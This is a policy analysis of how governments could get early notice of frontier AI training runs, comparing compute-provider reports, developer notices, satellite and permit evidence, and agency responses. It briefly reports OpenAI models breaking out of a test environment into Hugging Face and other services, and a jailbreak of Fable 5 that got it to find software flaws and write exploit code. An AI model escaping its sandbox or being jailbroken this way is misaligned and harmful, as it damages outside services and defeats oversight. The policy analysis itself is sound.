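| | Provider report | Developer notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 233 days in Larch's case | 186–234 days under the EU rule; 0–30 days under most American arrangements |
| Detail | Customer, site, chips, dates and approximate compute | Potentially everything, including data, test results and release plans |
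| Coverage | Rented clusters within the law's reach | Rented and in-house clusters, if the developer is covered and complies |
| Independence | Separate billing records, though the provider may have a stake in the customer | None without an outside evaluator |
| Cost | A day to a week of one manager's time a year for paperwork, by BIS's estimate, plus any extra measurement | At least 333 hours per company a year under BIS's 2024 proposal |

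Lawmakers chose these lead times. If Congress adopted the European trigger, American developers would have to give notice about as early as their providers could. Coverage and independence are harder to change by redrafting a law, because they depend on who holds the information.

### Are provider reports redundant?

One argument for getting notice from developers themselves is that they know more than compute providers. A cloud company can tell officials that the developer Larch has 100,000 chips, while Larch can tell them that it is training a coding model, that the second month went badly and that it hopes to release the model in September. Developers can also describe runs on clusters they own.

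There are also very few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five in discussing whether the government could test their models itself. Calling five companies every month would take almost no effort. On this view, a new reporting system for cloud companies would use effort and political goodwill to collect facts that officials could get by asking the developers.

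This is a good argument against making provider reports the main source of information about the leading laboratories, and for an easy improvement to the current bills. The FRONTIER Act's registration form could include the expected start date and size of any run above the threshold, with an update when the plan changes. That would give officials notice close to what Europe requires, without involving a cloud company.

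Relying on developers to give notice doesn't help when one keeps quiet. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) makes a similar point about independent monitors, arguing that the law should require them at every company. But even if every developer had to give notice, officials couldn't enforce the rule against a company they didn't know was training a model, because they wouldn't know its notice was missing. The cloud company knows the customer and has much less to gain from hiding the training run.

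The other reply is that developers would find it harder to leave things out if providers also reported. Suppose Larch tells the government its run used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just below an American threshold. The provider's closing report gives 3.6 to 4.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about four times as much. Larch might say that the rest was used for experiments. That would be believable if the provider had only an invoice, but not if its network records showed one job running across all 100,000 chips for 110 days.

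Reports from a compute provider can reveal a large omission in a developer's own report if the provider keeps good enough records, but they can't reveal false test results from a developer that reports its chips accurately. This check is also mostly unavailable for Google, Meta and xAI, so officials would be checking OpenAI and Anthropic more thoroughly than their competitors simply because those two rent their compute.

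### One run, two kinds of company

Suppose first that Larch is a famous laboratory that sells its models in Europe, has a testing agreement with CAISI and answers questions honestly. It mentions the training run to CAISI in December, before it has signed the lease for the chips, and notifies the Commission in January. The provider's report arrives a day or so later and confirms the site and the number of chips. In April Larch extends the lease and explains why, while the provider can report only the extension.

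In this case the provider's reports are almost redundant. They give officials some assurance they couldn't otherwise have that Larch's figures are right, but are unlikely to change what anyone does. Developer notice can also be more useful than provider reports when plans slip. Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A provider couldn't have reported that reason from its own records.

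Now suppose that Larch is a two-year-old start-up with rich investors, no revenue and no contact with the government. It has the same contract and trains the same model on the same dates, but it doesn't plan to sell in Europe and has no testing agreement. At $1.80 per chip-hour, its extended lease costs about $520 million.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, this Larch wouldn't have to register as a "large" developer, which needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, because it has no revenue. It would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish a report by September 16, the day of release. The June draft on which the bill is based wouldn't have covered Larch, because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, it required more than $50 million in revenue for a company to count as a frontier developer.

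A provider report would give officials Larch's name, owners and address on January 26. Officials would then have 233 days to contact Larch, instead of none.

Lawmakers could remove the revenue test and require every developer to give notice before training, which would be worth doing anyway. An honest start-up would then comply, but a dishonest one's decision would depend largely on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. FRONTIER's specific fine for developing a model without registering is $10,000 a day. From the start of training to release, that comes to about $2 million, less than half a percent of what Larch pays for its chips. A higher fine would help, but the provider report would probably deter Larch more, because it would make a missing notice obvious within weeks.

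A completely unknown entrant is probably rare, because spending half a billion dollars on chips is hard to keep secret when investors talk, engineers change jobs, and journalists follow both. Officials are more likely to face a company they have read about but never spoken to, whose plans they know only from rumours. A provider report would replace those rumours with a chip count and a start date. If the company bought its own chips instead, officials would have neither a provider's report nor a notice from the company, and their best chance of finding the run would be to notice the building that houses the chips.

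## Satellite images, power permits and other facility evidence

A developer that buys its own chips still has to house them. Larch's 100,000 chips would draw roughly 100 megawatts, which requires a very large building, a substation or power plant, and rows of outdoor cooling machines. Satellites can photograph all of this without anyone's permission. Epoch AI has used such images to map many of the world's largest AI data centers. A government could likewise find out where frontier runs are possible, and roughly how big they could be, without asking a compute provider, but finding out what a finished site is being used for is much harder.

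### Counting fans from orbit

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then study them in satellite images. They tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators and a substation. When they read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

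Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when a builder clears the land and puts on a roof. Counting fans takes commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel. The electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside gives a good idea of the computing equipment inside:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

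IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost exactly the same figure.

Permits also help estimate planned capacity. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air permit, which lists how many generators it will have and how powerful they are. Epoch AI found six sources on power at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

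Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The error can be larger if Epoch misidentifies the equipment. It once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

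As of November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30–78%. These sites probably host a larger share of frontier runs, because the database is weighted toward the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* sets the threshold for inclusion at roughly 100 megawatts when complete, or lower outside the United States. A developer could stay below that threshold by spreading a run over several smaller sites.

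*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic about satellites. It considers them unlikely to separate AI data centers from other data centers, and warns that analysts might confuse either with other industrial buildings. This is compatible with Epoch AI's success, because Epoch AI often starts from a news report or a company's announcement of what it is building, and a developer that wanted to keep a site secret wouldn't announce it.

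### From megawatts to a training run

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI ranked it the largest operational AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts of IT power. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts.

To convert power into chips, Epoch AI first allows 14% for equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the company as using about 210 megawatts for its first 110,000 chips, or 1.9 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. The whole site would then hold

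$$\frac{946{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.14 \times 1.9\ \text{kW}} \approx 437{,}000\ \text{chips}.$$

Epoch AI gives the site's peak speed as 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision, which works out to about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> per chip. At 40% utilisation, the site would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 32 hours. In 90 days it would perform

$$(2.2 \times 10^{21}) \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{27}\ \text{operations}.$$

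That assumes the developer uses every chip for one run, and uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout. The table varies the assumptions.

| Assumptions for a 90-day run | Whole site | A tenth of the site |
|---|---|---|
| IT power overestimated by a factor of 1.4; 16-bit; 30% utilisation | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| IT power correct; 8-bit; 40% utilisation | 6.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
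| IT power underestimated by a factor of 1.4; 8-bit; 40% utilisation | 9.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Together, the technical assumptions change the estimate by a factor of about five. The share of the site used for one training run changes it by a factor of ten in this table, and the estimate could fall to zero if all the chips are serving chatbots. Better satellite images would narrow the technical range but wouldn't help determine that share.

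The 946-megawatt figure also relies heavily on the company's own statements. SpaceX disclosed the chip counts and power of each phase in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI added up those phases and checked the total against satellite images. The visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900, so the company's claim was plausible. But Cleanview, which also tracks the site by satellite, estimates that it has roughly 550,000 chips, a quarter more than the filing implies.

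When a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI has to infer the type of chip from estimates of who bought what and when, and it often revises the results. In November 2026, according to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 184 to 170 megawatts and reduced the count of its main chip from 118,000 to 104,700. These corrections are small if the question is only whether a site could host a frontier run.

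### Turbines in Memphis

Grid-connection requests and air permits should give early warning, since a builder normally needs both before switching anything on, but they can fail badly, as they did at xAI's sites in and around Memphis.

The first site, Colossus 1, went live in July 2024 with a reported capacity of 150 megawatts and a grid connection of 8 megawatts, according to DatacenterDynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. An official who judged the cluster by its grid connection would have underestimated it almost twentyfold. xAI supplied the rest of the electricity with gas turbines and didn't apply for an air permit until January 2025.

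The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that has since sued xAI over its turbines, asked the county for the turbines' permits in August 2024 and learned that there were none. Its timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, records that an aerial survey in April 2025 found 35 turbines, though the permit application covered 15. The mayor said that only 15 were running. The group flew over again with a thermal camera and found that 33 of the 35 were giving off significant heat, according to its article *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*. County officials held that "temporary" turbines needed no permit, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected that view in January 2026.

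Something similar happened at Colossus 2. An xAI affiliate bought a former power-plant site across the state line in Mississippi in July 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to October. The company applied for a permit for 41 turbines on January 14, 2026, about three months later. Anyone relying on air permits would have learned of the cluster too late, but satellite images had shown land clearing next to the existing building in February 2025.

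Grid requests can also overstate demand. Malaysia has tightened its rules because data centers request more power than they use, a gap that w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026) calls "phantom" demand. *How to Catch a GPU* treats power records from cooperating utilities mainly as a complement to satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may draw far more electricity than an ordinary building would. A site with its own generators would not show up in the utility's records, but it would need space for the generators.

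### Filings, shipments and other traces

Of these sources, company filings are the best evidence of who uses a site. SpaceX's S-1 revealed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to use its data centers, and that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. A provider's contract report would contain similar information. But SpaceX disclosed these terms because it wanted to sell shares, and companies have some choice about what they include in such filings. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes a cost figure for the first Colossus 2 clusters that appeared in an earlier draft but not in the filed version.

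Chip shipments show which countries are gaining capacity. Epoch AI estimates where AI chips end up by combining customs records with domestic production figures, a method explained in its *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that such estimates can't show the US government how China uses its compute, and that officials would need a know-your-customer scheme or something similar to find out.

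*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the suppliers of other specialised data-center components as well as chips, because their records could reveal a hidden site. It also recommends monitoring social media and local news. Job advertisements could also help, for instance if a company started hiring data-center technicians in a town where it had no known building. Such advertisements would be a reason to order a satellite image, but weak evidence on their own.

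### Reports that facilities have to file

Some governments already collect information from data centers or plan to, mostly because of electricity, water and smuggling.

| Measure | Sites or chips covered | Main contents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Owner, operator, energy, equipment, data traffic | In force; due each May 15 for the previous year |
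| Malaysia's planned law | Chips under US export controls | Operator, location, chip imports, electricity use | Bill expected in 2027 |
| US bill H.R. 9183 | AI sites above 50 megawatts | Energy, water, pollution, noise, electronic waste | In House committees |

The European rule covers sites far too small for frontier training, since 500 kilowatts would run only about 500 H100-class chips, but its reports arrive late. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* gives the annual deadline as May 15, and EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive* notes that each report covers the preceding calendar year. If Larch had trained at a European site, the operator's report on the year of training would have been due eight months after the model's release. The report would have named the data center's owner and operator but not Larch, which would have been neither.

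Malaysia's plan is more relevant because it covers chips. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to know the number of chips and the operator and location of each data center. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

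Operators won't have to declare chips outside US export controls, so a cluster of Huawei chips could go unrecorded. In November, the ministry also had no details from operators about their Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes the analyst Royce Tan, who says most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Companies that rent out only space and electricity may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

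Power figures can't replace a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, though neither necessarily draws its rated power. Seventy megawatts could therefore supply 100,000 H100s or 70,000 B200s, not counting the rest of the servers. Together, the B200s would have about 1.6 times the processing performance of the H100s. Newly imported chips may also sit in storage, so a mismatch between imports and electricity use doesn't prove smuggling.

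In June, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report to the EPA every year, and the agency would publish the reports except for confidential business information. Larch's site would be well above that threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) raises the possibility that the new Democratic majority might prefer the 100-megawatt threshold in a separate bill on electricity costs, which Larch's site could fall just below.

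The reports wouldn't cover who uses the chips. The companion Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), mentions "user ownership and leasing arrangements" only as a topic for a one-off EPA study of environmental effects. Congress could add the names of large customers to the annual report quite easily, but a yearly report would still be too slow for early notice. An operator could also go six months past the deadline without filing before the EPA could fine it.

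Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), has better timing because it would require developers of AI data centers to disclose certain information before they build.

### Years of warning, for the first run

Construction gives earlier warning of a new data center than any provider report could. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Colossus 2 was unusually fast because xAI started with an existing building, but even so, 233 days passed between the first land clearing that Epoch AI records and the first working cluster. By contrast, the contract report on Larch reached the government only five weeks before training began.

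Facility evidence also covers clusters that developers own and clusters in other countries. Huawei's Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it could still perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks. American officials will never receive a provider report from Horinger, so even an estimate that is off by 40% is much better than none.

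Construction provides this warning only once per building, however, because a developer can train later models there without building anything new. The warning remains useful at the very top of the market because developers keep needing bigger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The warning would be much less useful if growth slowed and developers trained new models in existing buildings.

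### The same building with a new tenant

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SpaceXAI still owned the chips, and they stayed in the same building under the same cooling units, so satellite images would not have shown that Anthropic had gained the equivalent of 276,000 H100s.

Colossus 2 is more complicated because Anthropic, Cursor (which makes AI coding tools) and SpaceXAI itself all use it. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (2026) reports that Cursor ran reinforcement learning for its Composer model there, and that the start-up Reflection AI signed a contract on June 22 for immediate access to chips. At other sites, even the main user is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user of the site, although Google owns the chips.

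Images also can't distinguish training from serving users. An infrared camera may show that a data center is in use, because a working site should stay within a narrow temperature range all day, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But a site serving chatbot users is warm too. An analyst could look for the pattern of power use typical of training, but only with readings from a meter at the site.

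For the same reason, satellite images don't show when a training run starts. An analyst can infer that no run at Colossus 2 began before the first cluster came online in October 2025. After that, SpaceXAI could have started a run on any day without changing anything visible from above. Epoch AI's public page on the site lists only five high-resolution images, the latest from June 2026. A government that took an image every day could still miss the start of training, or an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September.

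### What is left for providers to report

Facility evidence can identify the site and give a rough upper limit on its computing power, so those are the least valuable details in a provider's report. Providers are most useful for reporting the customer's name, how many chips the customer has and on what dates. If their records are good enough, they can also report whether those chips are being used for training and whether they are running one job or several.

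A map of large sites would also make the reporting duty easier to enforce. Suppose officials count the cooling fans at Larch's Texas data center and estimate that it has room for 100,000 chips. If its operator has filed no reports, officials can ask the operator who the customers are. The operator may have a good answer, such as a dozen companies running chatbots on 8,000 chips each, but it can't plausibly claim that the building is empty if a thermal camera shows as much heat as a data center gives off at full capacity.

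The map is a weaker substitute when Larch owns the building, because officials have no provider to ask. They could still compare the site with Larch's own notice. If Larch reported 20,000 chips in a building with enough cooling for 100,000, it would have to explain the difference. If it reported all 100,000 but said they were serving customers when they were training a model, officials couldn't detect the false description from the fans and turbines.

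## How governments could act on early notice

Suppose the satellite images and the provider's report agree. Officials then know that Larch Models has 100,000 chips in Texas, that training starts on March 1 and that they may have 233 days before the model's release. How useful that time is depends on who reads the report, whom that person tells and what those people have the power to do.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through imagined emergencies, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights. It divides the government's job into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding to it, and finds gaps at every stage. A junior official might receive alarming news about a model and not know where to send it, and a senior official who did receive it might not understand why it was alarming.

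*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, and lists four things a receiving agency needs: information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. No US agency clearly has all four. BIS can compel answers and knows the chip trade, but it isn't the government's main centre of expertise on models. CAISI has that expertise but depends on companies' cooperation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, is good at keeping secrets but has little experience of regulating American companies.

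### From inbox to decision

BIS would be the natural recipient, since it handled all the earlier federal measures. Larch's report arrives on January 26. An analyst spends about an hour checking that the form is complete and the figures are consistent.

The analyst then compares the report with what the government already has: reports from other providers, notices from developers, export licences, sanctions lists and a map of large data centers. The comparison might show that Larch's founder also controls a second company that has just rented 50,000 chips elsewhere. A few days should be enough for this comparison if the company's ownership is simple.

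Judging the report's importance is harder, because a chip count looks much the same whether the customer is a famous laboratory or an unknown one. Wasil and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which "triggers" should activate an emergency plan. A similar rule would work for ordinary reports. BIS could, for example, send CAISI every report on a developer that has no testing agreement and plans to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Without such a rule, the outcome for Larch would depend on one analyst's judgment.

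Officials would then ask Larch what the model is for, when a testable version should exist, when staff will start using it, who is in charge of security and whether Larch plans to publish the weights. The last question is urgent because nobody can take back published weights, so officials would have to take any steps that might reduce the danger before the release. If BIS sent its questions on February 9 and allowed 30 days for a reply, as in its 2024 proposal, the answers would arrive by March 11, ten days into training and 189 days before release. CAISI could get some answers sooner by phone if Larch was willing to talk.

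Most reports would lead to modest steps. Officials would write down a contact name, set a tentative date for testing and look at the file again when the provider sent an update. They might also add Larch to a list of companies to visit. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers. Officials could use provider reports to identify when a sixth company should be added.

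### Who could do what

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary reviews of new models, divides the work among several agencies. The National Law Review explains that the NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its hacking abilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues directives and guidance on protecting government systems and helps operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, mainly advises on the benchmarks.

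Because the NSA's tests concern hacking, a model that was dangerous only in biology might not meet the definition. The NSA couldn't determine from a provider's report whether a model met the definition, since it needs the model to run its tests, but the report could give it advance notice that a model was coming.

In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will also review how agencies learn of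 AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and how they could respond under their existing powers.

All of those are failures of existing models. The Force could still recommend notice of training runs, and it is well placed to decide which agency should handle the notices. Wasil and colleagues thought a clear division of roles mattered because officials might have only days or weeks to respond in an emergency.

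The table sets out the main actions available to the US government. Most of the times are rough estimates.

| Action | Agency | Legal basis | Time needed | Is a provider's report enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the developer | BIS or CAISI | Defense Production Act for BIS; consent for CAISI | Days to 30 days | Yes |
| Scheduling tests and preparing evaluators | CAISI, with the NSA on hacking | Agreement with the developer | Weeks to schedule; months to recruit or build new tests | Yes, but the tests need a model |
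| Security advice and counter-espionage help | FBI, NSA and CISA | Existing advisory roles; the company's consent | Days for a briefing; months to secure a site | Yes |
| Emergency planning | White House, through the Super Intelligence Force | The president's authority over agencies | Months | Yes, for a general plan |
| Talks with allies | State and Commerce Departments | Ordinary diplomacy | Weeks to months | Only if the customer, owner or site is foreign |
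| Warning operators of critical infrastructure | CISA and the Treasury clearinghouse | Directives for federal agencies; advice for private operators | Hours to issue; weeks to repair software | No |
| Restricting foreign access to a model | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act | Immediate | No |

Officials can also ask a developer to limit a model's release. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The White House's request concerned the model's advanced capabilities, which officials couldn't have learned about from a chip count.

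### What a chip count can justify

A compute provider's report can justify a phone call, a security briefing or a provisional testing date, since these would do no harm if the developer turned out to be training a video recommendation system. It isn't enough to justify warning electricity companies, because they wouldn't know what to fix.

The extra time also matters much more for some jobs than for others. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) compares defences against hacking with defences against biological weapons. After Anthropic developed Mythos, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they may have needed only a few weeks. That work could start only once they had the model, so knowing about the training run seven months earlier wouldn't have shown them which flaws to repair. Vaccines, stockpiles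 of protective equipment and the monitoring of new pathogens can take far longer to prepare than Larch's whole project, so governments that want them should start without waiting for a report about any particular company.

Early notice is therefore most useful for work that takes a few months. CAISI could build tests for a kind of model it hasn't examined before. The NSA could arrange security clearances for the few Larch employees who would need to discuss classified results. The best use of the time is probably for the FBI to warn Larch about foreign spies before there is a finished model to steal. Wasil and colleagues argue that security has to be in place before a model becomes capable, because a government has few options once someone has copied the weights.

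Evaluators also need to prepare early for open models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that attackers can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, so evaluators need to design tests on the assumption that the safeguards will fail. They doubt that anyone could create such tests at the last minute. If Larch told CAISI in March that it planned to publish its weights, CAISI would have six months to prepare.

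### The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

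Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls completely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This account comes mostly from Anthropic, because the government never published the order or its reasons.

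A provider's report would have told officials months earlier that Anthropic was using a very large cluster. But officials had known about the Mythos line since April, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and records of chips or computing hours could not have helped them decide. The warning came from Amazon, which supplies computing power to Anthropic, but Amazon's researchers found the problem by using the model.

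Earlier notice might have helped officials prepare. They had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and apparently no milder measure ready than a ban on all foreigners. Anthropic has since proposed rating a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A government could have written such a scale in 2025 without knowing anything about Fable.

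The government could also have planned for the order's effect on allies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the order cut them off. With a list of those users, officials could have considered exempting them.

But the government already had about two months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable, and it didn't do these things in time. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days from June 2 to develop their benchmarks. If they had started when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, they could have finished around the time Fable came out. AEI, a think tank, describes the administration as "caught flat-footed by a capability jump".

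A chip count from a compute provider in 2025 probably wouldn't have made officials start checking models sooner, since Mythos's hacking abilities changed their minds. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, generally dismissed warnings about AI as hypothetical but conceded that the hacking risks from Mythos were more real. He was responding to evidence of the model's abilities, and a provider doesn't have that evidence.

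This case is strong evidence that knowing about a model early isn't enough. It is less informative about developers that officials have never met, because Anthropic was one of the companies officials knew best.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July 2026, officials already had plenty of contact with the company, which had signed its testing agreement nearly two years earlier.

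Reports from OpenAI's compute providers might have shown how many chips it was renting in Texas and when its largest run began. They wouldn't have shown that OpenAI was testing other models with access to tools, or that a gap in the test environment allowed access to the internet. A complete record of the largest run would have drawn officials' attention to the wrong model, since that run produced Astra, which OpenAI says wasn't involved.

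It would have been useful to ask OpenAI before the intrusion how it kept its tests isolated. A provider's report could have prompted that question, but so could any of CAISI's existing conversations with the company. There is little reason to think that one more notice would have prevented the intrusion.

Once the intrusion began, officials needed different information: whose models were responsible, which services they had entered and whether they had stopped. Incident reporting is the right way to get it. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In the most serious cases, the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress. Seven days is slow if a hack is still under way. New York's 72-hour limit would be better,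 and an immediate call to CISA would be better still, because CISA could warn other companies in time to fix the same vulnerabilities.

If the models had belonged to the unknown version of Larch, officials might have spent the first day finding out who ran the company and where its computers were. Wasil and colleagues suggest emergency guides that list contacts at AI companies and compute providers, and routine reports would keep such a list up to date. A current list might have saved hours or days, though only after the damage had started.

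### Too few people, too many alarms

Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that CAISI has the most AI expertise in the government and that most other agencies sorely lack it. They also think that neither the government nor outside testing firms are ready to examine models on a large scale before release. Reports on more models might seem pointless if the government can't test the ones it already knows about.

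Reading reports takes far less work than testing models. At the rate of about 57 large new models a year that Epoch AI's projections imply, an analyst who spent three days on each would need 171 working days, less than one person's year. If CAISI tested every one of those models for 30 days, however, it would have to run

$$\frac{57 \times 30}{365} \approx 4.7$$

tests at a time on average, and more when several companies released models in the same month. Early reports could help CAISI see those busy months coming and decide which models to skip, but they couldn't supply the testers.

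Companies can supply some of the missing capacity. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide computing power for their research. This help is useful, but an agency that can't test a model without the developer's engineers is in a weak position to challenge the results. Kolt and colleagues treat technical competence as something governments have to build themselves, which they expect to take considerable time.

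False alarms are also manageable as long as the response is small. If providers reported 100 large contracts in a year and only ten led to a model that CAISI wanted to test, officials would have made 90 unnecessary phone calls. If they had warned every power company about all 100, the companies would soon have stopped reading the warnings, including the ten that might have mattered. A second notice, confirming that training has started, would rule out many of the contracts for running chatbots.

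### Pressure to act on scale alone

An official who knows only that a company is using 400,000 chips may feel obliged to act. But compute is a poor guide to harm, argued Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher quoted by Semafor in 2023. Facial recognition, for example, has caused harm with far less compute than a large language model needs. A government that watched only the largest clusters could neglect such systems while worrying about a harmless weather model.

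Politicians can also propose drastic measures very quickly. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called for developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must. The White House chief of staff distanced the administration from the idea that evening. Hassett had evidence that the model could hack, but a politician who made a similar demand in response to a chip count would have even less evidence to justify it.

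Congress could deal with this by forbidding agencies to restrict a model or a training run on the basis of a provider's report alone. The prohibition would have to cover every relevant law. Executive Order 14409 rejected compulsory licensing on June 2, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to take Fable off the market. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, that power most likely came from the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

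That power is poorly suited to a dispute about software flaws, and would be even less suited to an unfinished model whose abilities nobody had tested. Because it controls foreign access to a technology, it wouldn't directly stop Larch from training with American staff. In practice, an order that suddenly excluded all of Larch's foreign engineers might stop the run.

### Political misuse

A government could use early notice to hurt a company it dislikes or to help a rival it favours. Officials who knew when the company would finish training could time an investigation or restriction to do the most damage. Kolt and colleagues list misuse by the intended recipients among the hazards of reporting. They also want the receiving agency to be independent, meaning that it has the incentives and motivation to carry out policy impartially. This independence would offer some protection against such misuse.

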